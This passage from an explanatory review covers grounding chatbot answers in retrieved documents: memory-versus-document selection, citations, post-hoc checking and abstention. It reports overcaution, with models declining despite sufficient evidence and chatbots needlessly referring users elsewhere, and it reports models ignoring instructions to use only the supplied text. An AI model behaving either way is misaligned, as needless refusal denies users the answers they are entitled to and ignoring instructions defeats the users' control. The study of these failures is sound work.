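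Suppose the chatbot's memory gives 5 pm for the library and the council's page gives 4 pm. A strong memory might make the prior margin −2. If the page ties 4 pm closely to the question, with a binding margin of 3, the score is −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 and the chatbot answers 4 pm. If the page only mentions 4 pm in passing, with a binding margin of 0.5, the score is −2 + 0.25 = −1.75 and the chatbot answers 5 pm.

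TrustMargin chooses between an answer from the model's memory and one based on documents. Averaged over two sets of multi-step questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 37.3 from memory, 36.3 from documents and 42.6 with TrustMargin, on a measure of word overlap. Always choosing the better answer would have scored about 50.2, so TrustMargin achieved 41% of the possible improvement over memory alone. It chose the document-based answer in 76% of the cases where that was better, and the answer from memory in 60% of the cases where that was better. It can't help when both answers are wrong, and it requires producing and scoring two complete answers.

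I would hesitate to use this method on facts that change. The prior margin counts against any answer to which the model gave a low probability before it searched, and a new closing time or officeholder will often be such an answer. The lenient threshold offsets some of this, but Xu and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia passages and didn't separate out facts that had changed since training.

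### Quotations and passage-level citations

The software around a model can also control what evidence the model sees when it writes the answer. Putting the whole page into the prompt and repeating the question both helped in Walters and colleagues' tests. The software can also make the model extract quotations first and write only from those, as WebGPT did. This is meant to reduce unsupported claims, and it gives the user something short to check. The comparisons between WebGPT and GPT-3 changed many things at once, though, so they don't show how much the quoting contributed. Quoting also removes context, so the model won't see a qualification two lines below the quoted sentence when it writes.

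Citation features, such as those in GopherCite and Anthropic's search tool, tie each part of an answer to a passage. They can prevent misquotation and invented web addresses, but not unsupported claims or post-rationalised citations. Their main benefit is probably that a reader can find a bad citation in seconds without searching a long page.

### Checking and revising a draft

A system can also write an answer first and check it afterwards, as LaMDA did. In *RARR* (2022), Gao, Dai and colleagues applied this to finished text from any model. Their system wrote questions about the text's claims, searched for answers, and edited the text where the evidence contradicted it. The researchers scored how well the evidence supported the revised text and how much of the original remained, since a system could otherwise get a perfect score for support by deleting nearly everything.

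More recent systems use the check in different ways. Google's product for businesses uses it to trigger another search. Chen and colleagues use it during training, when their judge compares drafts with web pages, so the finished model needs no checker when it answers.

Deleting unsupported sentences is easier than revising them, but it depends on an accurate checker. HallOumi, the classifier from the medical audit of Google's AI Overviews, correctly classified 76.1% of supported statements and 90.9% of unsupported ones. Suppose a system used it to filter 100 claims, of which 89 had support. It would remove 10 of the 11 unsupported claims, raising the share with support from 89% to more than 98%, but it would also remove 21 of the supported claims, nearly a quarter of them. A more lenient checker would keep more of the supported claims, but also more of the unsupported ones.

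A checker that deletes unsupported sentences could remove the most important ones. In the Christmas Eve example, a good reply gives the usual closing time and says that the council's page doesn't list hours for that day. No passage on the page states this, so the checker may well delete that second statement. The user would then see only the usual closing time and could mistake it for the Christmas Eve one. A safer rule would exempt statements about what the search didn't find, and send other doubtful sentences back for revision with the relevant passage attached.

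### Abstention and referral

Most remedies for unsupported answers also make the model more cautious, so a fair test has to count needless caution too. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, gave 39 models each question twice, once with a text that contained the answer and once with the key information changed so that it didn't. These are four of the results:

| Model | Answered without enough evidence | Declined despite enough evidence |
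|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning mode | 56.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no reasoning | 27.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning mode | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% |

Most of the models leaned towards answering. Some of their unsupported answers were correct, which suggests that those answers came from memory, despite instructions to use only the text.

When the researchers trained models on more examples with answers, the models gave more unsupported answers, and training on more examples of declining made them decline more often even when the text was sufficient. The source of the examples also mattered, because a model could learn to recognise the dataset instead of checking the evidence if the answerable questions came from one dataset and the unanswerable ones from another. Using answerable and unanswerable versions of the same question avoids that shortcut, but how many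 of each to include still depends, like the threshold for answering, on how serious a mistake would be.

No one appears to have tested a way to stop chatbots from needlessly referring users elsewhere, and training that rewards caution could easily make the problem worse. A developer could turn the FACTS benchmark's rule against evasive replies into a training penalty, but the penalty would not apply to a correct answer followed by needless advice to check the website.

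Zhang and colleagues' paired questions would be a good basis for an experiment. A referral would count as an error when the input contained the ordinary Saturday timetable. On Christmas Eve, with the same timetable, a referral would count as correct if it gave the usual hours and named the page or phone line that could confirm them.
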